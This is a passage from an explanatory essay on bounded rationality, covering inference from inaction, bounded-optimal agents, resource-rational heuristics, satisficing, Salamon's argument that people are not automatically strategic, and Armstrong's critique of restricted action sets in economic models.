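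0.9 × (1 − q) / (0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.1).

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people want X and 100 don't. If q is 95%, 855 of the 900 act and 45 don't. The 100 who don't want X don't act either. So 45 of the 145 people who don't act, or 31%, want X.

| Share of those wanting X who would act | Number wanting X who don't act | Chance that an inactive person wants X |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 45 | 31% |
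| 50% | 450 | 82% |
| 1% | 891 | 90% |

Hanson and Caplan's argument works only at the top of the table, where almost all who want X would act. The man who never telephones his brother belongs there, because nearly everyone who wants to talk to a brother thinks of ringing him. Armstrong and his cure belong below the bottom row, where inaction should barely change the observer's estimate. An observer who starts out 90% sure that a woman wants X should think indifference the likelier explanation for her inaction only if more than eight in nine of those who want X would act. If only half would find and use the means, he should still be 82% sure that she wants it.

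The same formula shows why a century without tests is much stronger evidence than a single year. Suppose that each year an employer who wants clever staff has a 5% chance of starting to use intelligence tests. After one year without tests, the observer's confidence that the employer wants clever staff falls only from 90% to about 89.5%. After a hundred years it falls to about 5%, because an interested employer would almost certainly have started by then.

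That result assumes a fresh chance every year. If half of the interested employers face a lasting obstacle that always stops them, a hundred years of inaction lowers the observer's confidence only to 82%. The law may be such an obstacle for American employers. A commenter pointed out that companies risk lawsuits if their tests exclude some groups disproportionately, an issue the Supreme Court considered in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Mowshowitz had long believed this too, but reports that Caplan thinks the evidence is against it, and notes that the military tests recruits successfully. Even if Caplan is right about the courts, employers who wrongly feared a lawsuit would have avoided the tests however much they wanted clever staff.

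## The view that people make good use of limited thinking

Some psychologists and computer scientists explain many missed opportunities as the result of a reasonable use of limited time for thinking. For example, an employer who isn't sure whether intelligence tests are legal could find out by reading fifty years of court decisions. She probably won't, and she may be right not to, because the reading would take weeks and the tests might improve her staff only a little.

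Stigler's job seeker also stops looking when looking further isn't worth the effort. But her only effort goes into gathering facts, and once she has them she immediately sees what they imply. The employer could have every court decision by lunchtime, and most of her work, figuring out what they imply, would still be left.

### Bounded optimality

A short essay on Edge, a website where scientists discuss their ideas, gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. Deciding to pull him clear is little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. A standard for judging real agents must therefore cover how long they spend choosing as well as what they choose.

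The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian defined this idea exactly in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A chess program could in principle find the best move every time, but it might take 10^50 times too long. Its designer could instead have it find the best way of thinking about each move, but that also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move. Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program, because the designer controls the program, which generates both the moves and the thinking.

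In their definition, M is a machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of situations it may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of what happens when M runs program l in those situations. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E).

A fully rational agent follows the best possible policy, while a bounded-optimal agent follows the best policy that a program on its machine can carry out in time. At least one program always meets this standard, though nobody may know which. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) programs, and Russell and Subramanian do not claim to know which of them plays the best chess.

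In one of their examples, an agent has to act at a deadline that falls at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds. It has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If no rule has finished by the deadline, the agent gets nothing. Suppose it also has an exact rule, which takes 9 seconds and produces an action worth 1. The table shows each rule's score when used alone, first with the original deadline and then with a random one between 0 and 20 seconds.

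| Rule | Value of its action | Chance of finishing within the 10-second range | Average score | Average score, 20-second range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| 9 seconds (exact) | 1.0 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With the shorter range, the five-second rule scores highest, at two and a half times the exact rule's score. Running the three original rules one after another scores the same, 0.25, so the extra thinking gains nothing. When the deadline may come as late as 20 seconds, the exact rule scores highest. Whether rough thinking is a good choice therefore depends on the situations the agent faces.

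In some tasks, running several rules in turn can work better than running one. Russell and Subramanian simulated a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. When about six letters arrived each minute, the best sequence of recognition programs did about 7% better than the best single program on the same machine.

The definition has an odd consequence for single problems. If the bet on the 10^100th binary digit of π were the only task, a bounded-optimal agent would win it, because one very short program contains the right answer. Any computer can run that program, though nobody can tell which one it is. Likewise, one of the programs a brain could run would have had Armstrong type out his cure. The standard becomes reasonable only when the same program has to deal with so many problems that it can't store all the answers in advance.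 It therefore applies to a person's general way of thinking, and can't be used to settle whether one particular missed opportunity was a mistake.

### Resource rationality

The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to human beings. They suppose that a brain can carry out only certain heuristics, which are simple procedures for reaching a decision or a judgement. The best heuristic h for a situation is the one that maximises

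the expected utility of the result − the expected cost of running h.

The cost covers the time, attention and memory that h takes up, valued at what the person could otherwise have done with them.

Suppose the tenant, who values her time at $30 an hour, can choose her insurance in three ways. She can renew without a thought. She can compare prices and switch, which takes two hours and saves her $600. Or she can compare prices and also read every clause of every policy, which takes another 20 hours and on average finds cover worth a further $200. Those 20 hours are worth $600 to her, more than she would gain by reading, so she should compare only the prices. She will occasionally buy a policy with a bad exclusion that a careful reader would have spotted, but that doesn't make her method a bad one. Renewing without a thought would be a bad method, because it would save her $60 of time and lose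 her $600.

The tenant doesn't have to do these sums. Lieder and Griffiths think that people already have good heuristics for most decisions, from evolution, childhood development and learning, and usually apply those. They say this is the main difference between their theory and Stigler's, in which the searcher has to solve the problem herself.

On this account, it makes sense for people to repeat what worked last time, because it spares them a long calculation. Even having goals is a shortcut. An agent with unlimited computing power would score every outcome and have no use for goals. A person who works backwards from a goal can ignore most of the actions open to her, though she will miss some good ones.

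The theory also addresses how much people should think. Lieder and Griffiths describe a model by Vul and colleagues in which a person imagines possible outcomes before acting. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining one outcome, she should imagine only one. She should imagine more outcomes when more depends on the decision. The model supports snap decisions about small things, but it makes Salamon's trainees harder to excuse, because so much depends on a choice of career.

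Lieder and Griffiths propose five steps for turning the idea into a model that researchers can test. They first state the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. Next they assume which computations it can use, what these cost and how much a more accurate answer is worth. From this they derive the procedure with the best balance of accuracy and cost, and then they compare its predictions with what people do. If the two disagree, they revise the problem or the assumed limits and go round again, unless the assumptions are already realistic. (How close people come to the standard is a question for experiments, and Lieder and Griffiths thought it too early to say.)

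### Imagining the outcomes of Russian roulette

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018), use this approach to explain why rare disasters influence people's decisions so much. In their model, a person can estimate an action's expected utility only by imagining possible outcomes one at a time, and each takes a while to imagine. She averages the utilities of the outcomes she has imagined and acts if the average is positive.

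Suppose somebody offers a game of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, to a person who decides by imagining possible outcomes. Surviving brings a thrill worth 1 and dying is worth minus a billion, so she should refuse. If she imagines outcomes at their true odds, she has a five in six chance of picturing survival each time. She will accept if she never imagines dying, and the chance of that after n imagined outcomes is (5/6)^n. With ten outcomes, it is still 16%. She needs to imagine 38 outcomes to bring it below 1 in 1,000, and 51 to bring it below 1 in 10,000.

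Most real dangers are much rarer than this. Lieder and colleagues also consider someone who rides a motorcycle without a helmet and has a one-in-a-million chance of an equally terrible accident. The ride has an expected utility of about minus 1,000, but a person who imagined outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the accident.

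She would do better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they happen. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) gives a simple rule, which is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the absolute value of its utility. In Russian roulette, death then gets a weight of a billion sixths and survival a weight of five sixths, so she imagines surviving only about five times in a billion. Lieder and colleagues derive a slightly different rule, which multiplies an outcome's probability by the distance between its utility and the action's expected utility. When there are only two possible outcomes, this rule makes her imagine each of them half the time.

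| How she picks outcomes to imagine | Share involving the bullet | Number needed to miss it less than once in 1,000 | Less than once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds | 17% | 38 | 51 |
| Probability × distance from the expected utility | 50% | 10 | 14 |
| Probability × absolute utility | almost 100% | 1 | 1 |

Both shortcuts bring death to mind far more often than one time in six. The procedure partly corrects for this by giving less weight to outcomes it over-represents, but the correction is incomplete with only a few imagined outcomes and has no effect with only one. Lieder and colleagues accept the bias because the estimates vary much less from one occasion to the next, which makes them more accurate overall.

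This account seems circular, since a person would have to know which outcomes are extreme before imagining them. Lieder and colleagues answer that memory makes extreme outcomes easier to recall. In their model, an experience leaves a stronger memory trace the further its utility is from what the person is used to, and stronger traces are recalled more readily. A gambler who has lost a dollar more than a thousand times and won $1,000 once may recall the win about as often as the losses. The answer is less convincing for dangers that a person has never experienced, unless hearing about them leaves similar traces.

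If the model is right, a woman who turns down a job abroad because she keeps picturing a plane crash may want the job very much. Griffiths says that someone making decisions about a twenty-year career who can plan only about five years ahead benefits from overestimating the chance of good events. But in both cases the person is weighing something she has already thought of, and the roulette model doesn't explain why a good option would never occur to someone.

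### Putting a price on information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun describe limited thinking without saying which procedure a person follows. Their model starts from a default distribution p0, which gives the probability of each action if the person doesn't think at all. Thinking lets her move to a better distribution p, and she pays for the distance between them. She chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/p0(a)].

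The first sum is her expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if she keeps to her defaults and grows as she moves away from them. Each unit of divergence carries a penalty of 1/β, so a high β means that the penalty for thinking is small.

At the best p, she can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This requires U(a) − (1/β) ln[p(a)/p0(a)] to be the same for every action she might take, and rearranging gives

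p(a) ∝ p0(a) exp(βU(a)).

If β is zero, she follows her defaults. As β grows, she becomes more likely to take the best action, provided p0 gives it a nonzero probability.

Suppose by default the tenant renews her insurance 99 times in 100, and switching is worth $540 to her after subtracting the value of the two hours.

| Price of one unit of divergence | Chance that she switches |
|---|---|
| Unlimited (β = 0) | 1% |
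| $200 | 13% |
| $100 | 69% |
| $50 | 99.8% |

At a price of $200, she probably renews, even though she wants the $540 and has no hidden dislike of paperwork. Doubling the gain to $1,080 would raise her chance of switching from 13% to 69%. She would never take an action with a default probability of zero, however valuable, just as if it were missing from her action set.

Economists have a closely related theory called rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. In this theory, people divide their limited attention in the best possible way among the things they could find out. According to Lieder and Griffiths, the theory can explain why some consumers don't spend less as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free. Economists measure the attention a person uses by how closely her choices follow the state of the world. This measure is the average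 divergence between her choices in each state and her overall choices, so the same formula applies, with her overall choices as p0.

She now also chooses her defaults, based on what she expects to face. When the defaults p0 are fixed, adding an option can only lower the probability of choosing the existing ones, but Matějka and McKay showed in 2015 that under rational inattention it can make a person more likely to choose one of them. The theory fits less well where people ignore some facts completely and attend closely to others. The economist Xavier Gabaix has built a model in which people consider only a few variables and assume ordinary values for the rest.

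However, divergence is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. If someone starts from even odds, the penalty for choosing between 0 and 1 for a binary digit of π is at most 0.69/β, whether it is the first digit or the 10^100th, which nobody could ever compute. The penalty for picking out one option from a trillion is only twice that for picking out one from a million, although someone who had to check the options one by one would need a million times as long. A modeller could put the person's ignorance of the digit into U, but the model would then assume the limit it was supposed to explain. The formula describes inattentive tenants much better than it describes Armstrong.

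### Deciding how long to think

Thinking takes time and effort, and so does deciding how much to think. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The simplest description of her decision lists only the sums she could save. A fuller one includes the ways she could work out the sum, such as copying a colleague or building a spreadsheet. She could also think about which method to use, and about how to make that choice. Each description improves on the one before because it includes more of her choices, and the series has no obvious end. But as the descriptions get longer, they look less like a decision that a person with limited time really faces.

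This is close to the paradox that Savage suspected. Lieder and Griffiths avoid it in their account of psychology, because they hold that evolution and experience have already chosen people's heuristics, much as a programmer chooses them for a machine. This is a good answer for things people do every day. It is weaker for unfamiliar decisions, such as a first pension or a choice of career, and these include many of the missed opportunities that need explaining. Lieder and Griffiths accept that their method is hard to apply where people are new to a situation, or rarely meet it and lose little by handling it badly.

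It also leaves open what would be rational for the saver. Simon answered that behaviour is rational in the relevant sense "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Some theorists extend this idea to a series of ever fuller decision problems. They prove that the series eventually converges, find the best option at that point, and count as rational whatever follows from it. But reaching that point typically takes uncountably many steps, which is strange to expect of limited agents.

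Thorstad's main objection is that this approach makes a single judgment about things that should be judged separately, because people can make a mistake at one level of their thinking without making one at every level. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. But there is evidence that they know their quick method may be wrong, so they don't seem to be failing to monitor their own thinking.

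Thorstad's own solution, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, is to assess each level separately, so that approving of a way of thinking does not by itself imply anything about the attitudes it produces. The saver can ask whether $3,000 is the right amount, and also whether an evening with a spreadsheet was a sensible way to decide. She can answer either question without first settling all the levels above it.

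The separation also deals with a puzzle about satisficing. Thorstad imagines someone booking a hotel for a conference who will take the first room that costs under $150, has three stars and breakfast, and is within five miles. She passes over an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, and books a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth, the rational thing is "to be irrational". Judging her choice separately from her search avoids this paradox, because she chose a worse room than she could have had but searched sensibly.

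### Sugar and fat

In his talk, Griffiths made the same point as Armstrong about a cure for cancer. The political scientist Robert Axelrod then raised a different kind of failure, which he said isn't a matter of limited calculation. People keep eating too much sugar and fat even after somebody has told them that it's bad for their health.

Griffiths replied that he wasn't claiming to explain every poor choice this way. He argued that if people already use good strategies for their limited resources, it makes more sense to change their surroundings than their strategies. Axelrod added that one can also improve the resources, since somebody who has learned calculus can think about rates of change in ways that others can't.

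This large concession covers the typist who has left a typing program unopened for a year and Salamon's own trouble with exercise, because both people know what would help.

A defender might concede less, because resisting a biscuit takes mental effort that a tired person may have better uses for. Lieder and Griffiths cite research that explains occasional lapses of self-control as the result of weighing such effort against its benefits. That explanation is plausible for one biscuit after a long day, but less so for years of overeating, unless resisting takes very great effort. The defender would then need evidence of that effort besides the overeating, to avoid inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, as Becker did with the tenant's hatred of paperwork.

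In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs make a similar complaint about the theory as a whole. They object that its models limit time in one case, memory in another and attention in a third, which lets a researcher find a limit to fit almost any behaviour. They would prefer a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Lieder and Griffiths had already warned that careless assumptions about limits could make irrational behaviour look rational. They recommend measuring the limits separately, for example by testing how fast someone carries out simple mental operations, and checking whether the model predicts behaviour it wasn't built to fit. They admit that such measurements are still difficult. At worst, they write, resource rationality could be a template for "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than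 the usual ones.

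## The view that people do not search for effective means

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) pointed out that researchers can watch people decide, even second by second, and needn't infer everything from market totals. He therefore had little patience with as-if explanations. He thought people mostly look until they find something good enough, without weighing whether further search would be worthwhile. Salamon goes further and argues that people often don't look for effective means at all. On either account, someone can badly want a goal and not pursue it because she never looked for a good way to reach it.

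### Looking until something is good enough

In his 1955 paper, Simon gives the example of a person selling a house. Buyers turn up one at a time, and she may have to accept or refuse each offer before she hears the next. She starts with an aspiration level, the lowest price she would find satisfactory, and sells to the first buyer who meets it. She lowers this level if satisfactory offers are hard to find, and raises it next time if they come easily. Simon first called this "satisficing" in a 1956 follow-up paper, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs's research survey, *Satisficing* (2022).

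Suppose she starts at $18,000 and takes off $1,000 after every two refusals.

| Offer | Amount | Her aspiration level | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14,500 | $18,000 | Refuses |
| 2 | $16,200 | $18,000 | Refuses, then lowers her level |
| 3 | $15,800 | $17,000 | Refuses |
| 4 | $17,400 | $17,000 | Sells |

If the next two buyers would have offered $16,500 and $21,000, she never finds out that she could have sold for $21,000 by holding firm at $18,000. She would have taken the second offer if she had started at $16,000, and she would still own the house if she had insisted on $22,000.

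She could respond to poor offers by lowering her level or by advertising in another town. Simon calls people persistent to the extent that they respond to failure by looking for new options rather than settling for what they have. He noticed that people sometimes look for new options without prompting. When he gave students and friends a business problem in which one option promised either a large profit or ruin, they were very reluctant to keep to the options allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

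But in this model, nothing prompts a person to search while her present arrangements satisfy her. A two-finger typist whose emails go out on time has met her standard, so she doesn't look for a typing program, even if faster typing would save her an hour a week and she would value that hour highly.

### Why Simon denied that this was optimising

An economist could reply that the seller is optimising after all. Waiting for offers is costly, and her aspiration level may be the best one given that cost, as in Stigler's search model. Simon complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization".

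Simon showed how to calculate a seller's best acceptance price in the appendix to his 1955 paper. Today's best acceptance price equals the average price she can expect if she refuses today's offer and chooses well from then on. Suppose every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $14,000 and $22,000, and she must accept the last one. With one offer still to come, she should refuse anything below $18,000, the average offer. With two to come, she should refuse anything below $19,000, because half the time the next offer will beat $18,000 and average $20,000, and the other half she will go on to the last offer and get $18,000 on average. With three to come, she should refuse anything below about $19,560.

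To work this out, she has to know how likely each price is on every later day. Simon doubted that real sellers know this, and thought they start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust, "without ever making probability calculations". People also generally don't know how much time, effort or money further search would take. In many choices they lack a common scale for the things they care about, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. Having to estimate whether more search is worthwhile would add another hard problem to one that is already too hard for them.

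In the lecture, Simon conceded that an aspiration level that adapts to experience might in the long run lead to the same choices as optimal search. His claim was about how people choose, and it matters most where they have not had long to learn from experience.

Researchers can't tell from a house's sale price whether the seller was optimising or satisficing, because in the example both kinds of seller start with a high price and lower it. Artinger and colleagues therefore argue that researchers have to study what people look at and when they stop looking. They describe a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin in which participants had to work out each option's value from a set of positive and negative numbers and show which option they preferred at each moment. Participants examined the options one by one, switched to better ones as they found them, and stopped when one exceeded their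 aspiration level.

Used-car dealers do much the same with real money. In a 2016 study, Artinger and Gigerenzer found that almost all of them start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can therefore have different prices because one has been there longer. An economic model of market equilibrium matched the average price and the spread of prices, but not how each price changed over time. The dealers' rule suits their circumstances, because they cut prices sooner in densely populated areas with more competitors, where they learn faster that a car won't sell. But dealers can learn from every car they sell, while a person choosing her first career has had no such practice.

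### Salamon's calculus test

In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Salamon asks why a randomly chosen eight-year-old would fail a calculus test. Almost all possible answers are wrong and nothing guides him to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose that he fears success. She thinks adults fail to reach their goals for the same reason. Most courses of action are extremely ineffective, and no evolutionary or cultural force has been strong enough to direct people to the few that work.

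Her post replies to another LessWrong user, who had imagined a man who wants only to be a great comedian and tries to become one by watching re-runs of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon says people commonly choose actions this way, by remembering the goal and doing something that feels connected with it. She lists eight things that they don't do automatically. The table summarizes her list and illustrates what each step might mean for the comedian.

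| Step | What the comedian might do |
|---|---|
| Ask what you are trying to achieve | Decide whether being the best matters more than earning a living |
| Ask how you could tell, and track progress | Count the laughs at each performance |
| Become curious about anything that would help | Wonder why one joke works and another fails |
| Gather that information | Ask working comedians how they learned |
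| Test many methods, including unfamiliar ones | Try writing alone, writing with a partner and improvising |
| Put most of the remaining effort into what works best | Give up the re-runs if they don't help |
| Make sure you really want the goal, and settle doubts in advance | Find out whether he can stand working every weekend |
| Use surroundings and company to stay motivated | Book a weekly slot alongside friends who also perform |

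The trainees who never compare salaries and the two-finger typists each skip at least one of these steps. So do people who spend their Saturdays trying to enjoy themselves without keeping track of which activities they enjoy. Even people who are good with numbers take precautions against illness and car accidents without looking up which is the greater risk. Most people also settle into one way of studying or writing, although the few alternatives they have tried have sometimes helped a great deal.

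Simon saw something like the comedian's mistake in the 1930s, when he studied Milwaukee's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies that ran them seemed to agree about the aims but kept quarrelling over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but they had no way to measure that. One saw playgrounds as green spaces in a grey city, the other as places where children could play with adult guidance. Simon concluded that when people can't connect a goal with particular actions, they judge their actions by a lesser goal that they can connect with them. The comedian may be doing this too, since he can easily tell how much comedy he has watched but not how much funnier he has become.

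The last part of Salamon's argument is that knowing what would be good for her, such as exercise, doesn't automatically change what she is drawn to or afraid of. She could train her motivations, for example by walking many times across the glass floor of a tall building or picturing ice cream as disgusting, but people don't automatically do that either.

Salamon also writes that perhaps 5% of people reason well enough in the abstract to understand why the steps would be useful once somebody has pointed them out. The figure is a guess, given without a source, and may be much too low, since ordinary careers advice already includes several of the steps.

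### Copying other people

People can find means with little effort by copying each other. Mowshowitz remarks that people seldom do things that others don't typically do, which suggests that they rely heavily on copying. A school-leaver may compare universities because everyone in her class is doing so, without asking whether a degree would get her what she wants. Perhaps much of what looks like planning is copied habit. It is hard to learn from experience how to plan a career, because the results come decades later and depend on many other things. Copying avoids this difficulty. If people tend to copy those who have done well, useful habits can spread even if nobody understands why they work.

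People rarely try an effective action that nobody around them takes. A typist in an office full of two-finger typists may never think of learning another way, while someone who went to secretarial college touch-types without ever having considered the alternatives. If this account is right, a good method should spread from friend to friend and from firm to neighbouring firm, even if it would have been equally useful everywhere from the start. Hidden drawbacks would not produce that pattern unless having a neighbour who used the method made it easier to adopt.

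Copying can't explain how the first person came to do something. But copying can be strategic, depending on whom people copy. Salamon's own examples of gathering information include asking how other people have reached the same goal. In May 2026, LessWrong user chrislakin adapted her list for people trying to improve their mental and emotional lives. In that version, people don't automatically ask who like them has solved the problem and then copy the most successful plans, or avoid practices that seem to have kept their friends stuck for years.

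### Whether this explains the failure or only describes it

Saying that the trainees are badly paid because they didn't search explains nothing if their low pay is the only evidence that they didn't search. Becker's hidden costs raised the same difficulty. But here researchers can get separate evidence of searching, by asking trainees before enrolment which salaries they have looked up or by recording which pages they open. A trainee who had compared twenty salaries and still chose badly would be evidence against Salamon's explanation.

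The calculus test is a poorer comparison than it appears, because adults don't choose actions at random. Most keep jobs, raise children and find their way home. So the argument depends on the claim about evolutionary and cultural forces, which can be tested. If that claim is right, people will use effective methods where teaching, competition or quick results reward doing so, and ineffective ones elsewhere. The used-car dealers fit this prediction, and so do the trainees, who choose once and may never learn what they missed. But Salamon doesn't measure these forces, and without an independent measure it is too easy to call them strong wherever people do well and weak wherever they do badly.

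Going through all eight steps for every small goal would also be foolish, and Lieder and Griffiths would expect sensible people to skip them when little is at stake. This objection doesn't apply to the salary and typing examples, because the search takes a few hours and the benefits last for years. Hanson's explanation may still apply to them. chrislakin asks why someone who says she wants to learn Chinese downloads Duolingo, a language-learning app, and guesses that such people are really aiming at something other than results. Nothing in the longer list rules out Hanson's explanation, since a person who mainly wanted a pleasant daily game would skip the same steps as one who wanted to learn Chinese but didn't know how.

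### Simple rules that beat calculation

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer agrees that people use simple rules instead of the calculations textbooks recommend, but he thinks the rules often give better results. His "fast and frugal" heuristics use very little information. Using less information can help because a formula with many adjustable weights will partly fit chance patterns in the cases used to set them. Those patterns make the formula's predictions worse when there are few cases or the world has since changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on small data sets, counting the points for and against a prediction commonly predicts better than linear regression, which calculates the best-fitting weight for each point. However, no single simple rule does well on every data set.

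Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Gigerenzer and a colleague (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested one such rule against Google Flu Trends. The rule predicts that this week's share of American doctor visits that are flu-related will equal the latest official weekly figure. To estimate this share, Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search queries for signs of flu and combined 45 variables. After their model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, they increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated the share in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

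Between March 2007 and August 2015, the simple rule was off by an average of 0.20 percentage points and Google's model by 0.38. Both methods were useful, since always predicting no flu would have been off by an average of 1.8 points, according to Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*.

The result supports Gigerenzer less than it seems to. Google had plenty of data, so the test shows the advantage of adjusting quickly to change, not of coping with scarce information. A regression that, like the simple rule, used only the last official figure did as well as that rule when its two weights were updated every week. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with the figures a forecaster would have had at the time, before officials revised them. The average error was 0.27 points for the simple rule, 0.24 for the regression and 0.42 for Google. Most of the advantage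 over Google therefore came from using last week's official figure, and little from avoiding calculation.

Managers at an airline and a clothing firm are a better example of ordinary people finding good rules. They assumed that customers who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. In a 2008 study that Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe, this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers, compared with 27% for a standard statistical model. At the clothing firm, the rule misclassified 17% and the model 25%. The two methods tied at an online CD retailer.

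These successes are evidence against the idea that anyone who ignores information must be choosing badly, but they are much weaker evidence against Salamon's view. The managers had a clear question and years of experience with customers, and Artinger and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such heuristics by observing experts. The rules also help people judge cases they are already considering, so a manager may have an excellent rule for spotting lost customers and never have thought of asking them why they left.

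### Whether people can learn to search

Salamon believes that people can train themselves to be more strategic. She cites people she knows who are far more strategic than she is, which shows that people differ but not that training caused the difference. She asked whether any of her readers had done so. One reader complained that the others preferred debating human intelligence to proposing remedies, and claimed that study and practice can greatly improve how people identify and achieve their goals. He recommended time-management books and courses. But people whom a course has helped are more likely to recommend it than those who gave up on it.

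The evidence is better for narrower skills. Artinger and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could learn from experience came close to the best rule for when to stop searching. Firms can learn too. Simon mentions some agreement that American companies cut their stocks of goods significantly after they adopted formal methods for calculating when to reorder and how much. In both cases the same decision comes up repeatedly, so people can see what works. Neither case is much evidence about choices that people make only once or twice in their lives.

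Researchers could test whether the steps can be taught for those choices by giving a randomly chosen group a course in them and comparing how that group and everyone else were doing several years later. chrislakin observes that people don't automatically check whether an intervention has improved anyone's life months or years afterwards. The researchers would need to see whether people who took the course looked for better ways of reaching goals that it never mentioned. Otherwise, someone who learned on the course to compare salaries might only have copied one more habit from other people. Some field trials tell people about one better option, but that would not test whether people can learn the steps.

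## How limited reasoning differs from having fewer options

An economist could describe Salamon's trainees without mentioning any failure to search, by saying that each trainee picked the best-paid career on her list and that the better careers weren't on it. Armstrong used his story about the cancer cure to argue that a restricted action set like this is different from bad reasoning. The two are easy to confuse because they often predict the same behaviour.

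### What economic models leave out

Armstrong observed that economists often represent limited reasoning by giving people fewer options. The typical agent in their models reasons perfectly, but only about a handful of goods or gambles. She can't invent a new technology, search online for a substitute, beg, befriend someone who owns what she wants, start a crowdfunding page, found a political movement or start a rebellion. Real people can do all these things, and a few people actually do them.

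He accepted the device, which works well in simple models, as long as modellers know they are using it. He objected to concluding from a good fit that people are rational. Suppose a man buys soup for lunch whenever it costs less than $4 and a sandwich otherwise. A model with two goods and a perfectly rational agent fits every lunch he buys. The bakery next door gives its unsold sandwiches to anyone who asks at two o'clock. The man would happily wait for one, but he has never thought of asking. The fit is evidence that he chooses consistently between soup and sandwiches, but not that he has found the best lunch he could get, because the free sandwiches aren't in the model.

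Armstrong agreed with economists that people are more rational than they may seem. But he called it "colossally erroneous" to think them even mostly rational, and claimed that, compared with a rational agent, they achieve their goals barely better than agents who act at random. He gave no measurement, and the claim depends on the scale used. Someone who moved her muscles at random would die within days, so anyone who can feed themselves does well by comparison. If the top of the scale is an agent who cures cancer overnight, however, an ordinary successful life may look close to the bottom.

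He also warned that people used to short lists of options may expect an AI to choose from a similar list, when an intelligent robot could take actions that no human can.

He wrote mainly because more sophisticated models will eventually have to drop the device and define bounded rationality directly. Adding the missing actions to the agent's list while keeping the agent perfectly rational can make a model much less accurate. Once the list includes every text that Armstrong could have typed, the model predicts that he types the cure. Short lists therefore differ from the missing friction in elementary physics, to which a defender might compare them, because putting friction back makes a physics model more accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of this kind for theories about ideal agents, in which theorists start simple and add the complications later.

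### A list of what the person is considering

One reader of Armstrong's argument was more optimistic about the device. This reader took the action set to contain only the actions a person is considering and choosing between, whatever else she could physically do. On this reading, the action set describes her mind and is a vital part of explaining limited reasoning. The reader agreed that the explanation is incomplete without an account of why she considers only those actions.

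This answers part of the complaint. The man at lunch is choosing between soup and a sandwich, so a list of those two options describes his thinking better than a list of everything he could do. Consideration-set models make the same assumption about the tenant who never notices the best insurer.

Armstrong replied that people don't behave as if they had a fixed-length list of actions and could consider each one equally easily. Sometimes their lists are tiny, and sometimes they do something completely unexpected. Usually they have a few obvious actions and a much larger number they might think up with effort. The reader then proposed that the list changes over time, and that one action on it can be trying to think of more. A modeller would have to describe how people discover actions, which the reader called "a pretty daunting task".

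Letting the list of options grow still leaves one unrealistic assumption, that the person knows exactly what each action is worth as soon as it is on the list. Suppose a stranger leaves a thousand draft cancer treatments on Armstrong's desk. Only one works, and published research is enough to show which. Armstrong leafs through them all, so every draft is now on his list. A fully rational agent who had read the research would pick out the right one at once, but Armstrong would be hardly any closer to his patent because he could not tell which one works.

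Another reader asked how to measure such a limit, and suggested either the number of computations needed to reach the answer or the answer's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Kolmogorov complexity would be a poor measure of difficulty, since a tiny program can print the 10^100th binary digit of π, but nobody can work out that digit. Counting computations handles this case better. Armstrong thought the measure for human beings would have to be much more complicated, and take account of how complex an action seems to people and of how and when they look for alternatives.

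### Karpov, the safe and the article

Moral philosophers have run into the same problem. Objective consequentialism holds that people ought always to do what will in fact have the best consequences. Many philosophers also accept that nobody ought to do something she can't do. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that the doctrine breaks this rule, because people cannot produce the best consequences available to them. She compares this to playing chess against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. She can't beat him, even though she is able to make each move in at least one sequence that would beat him.

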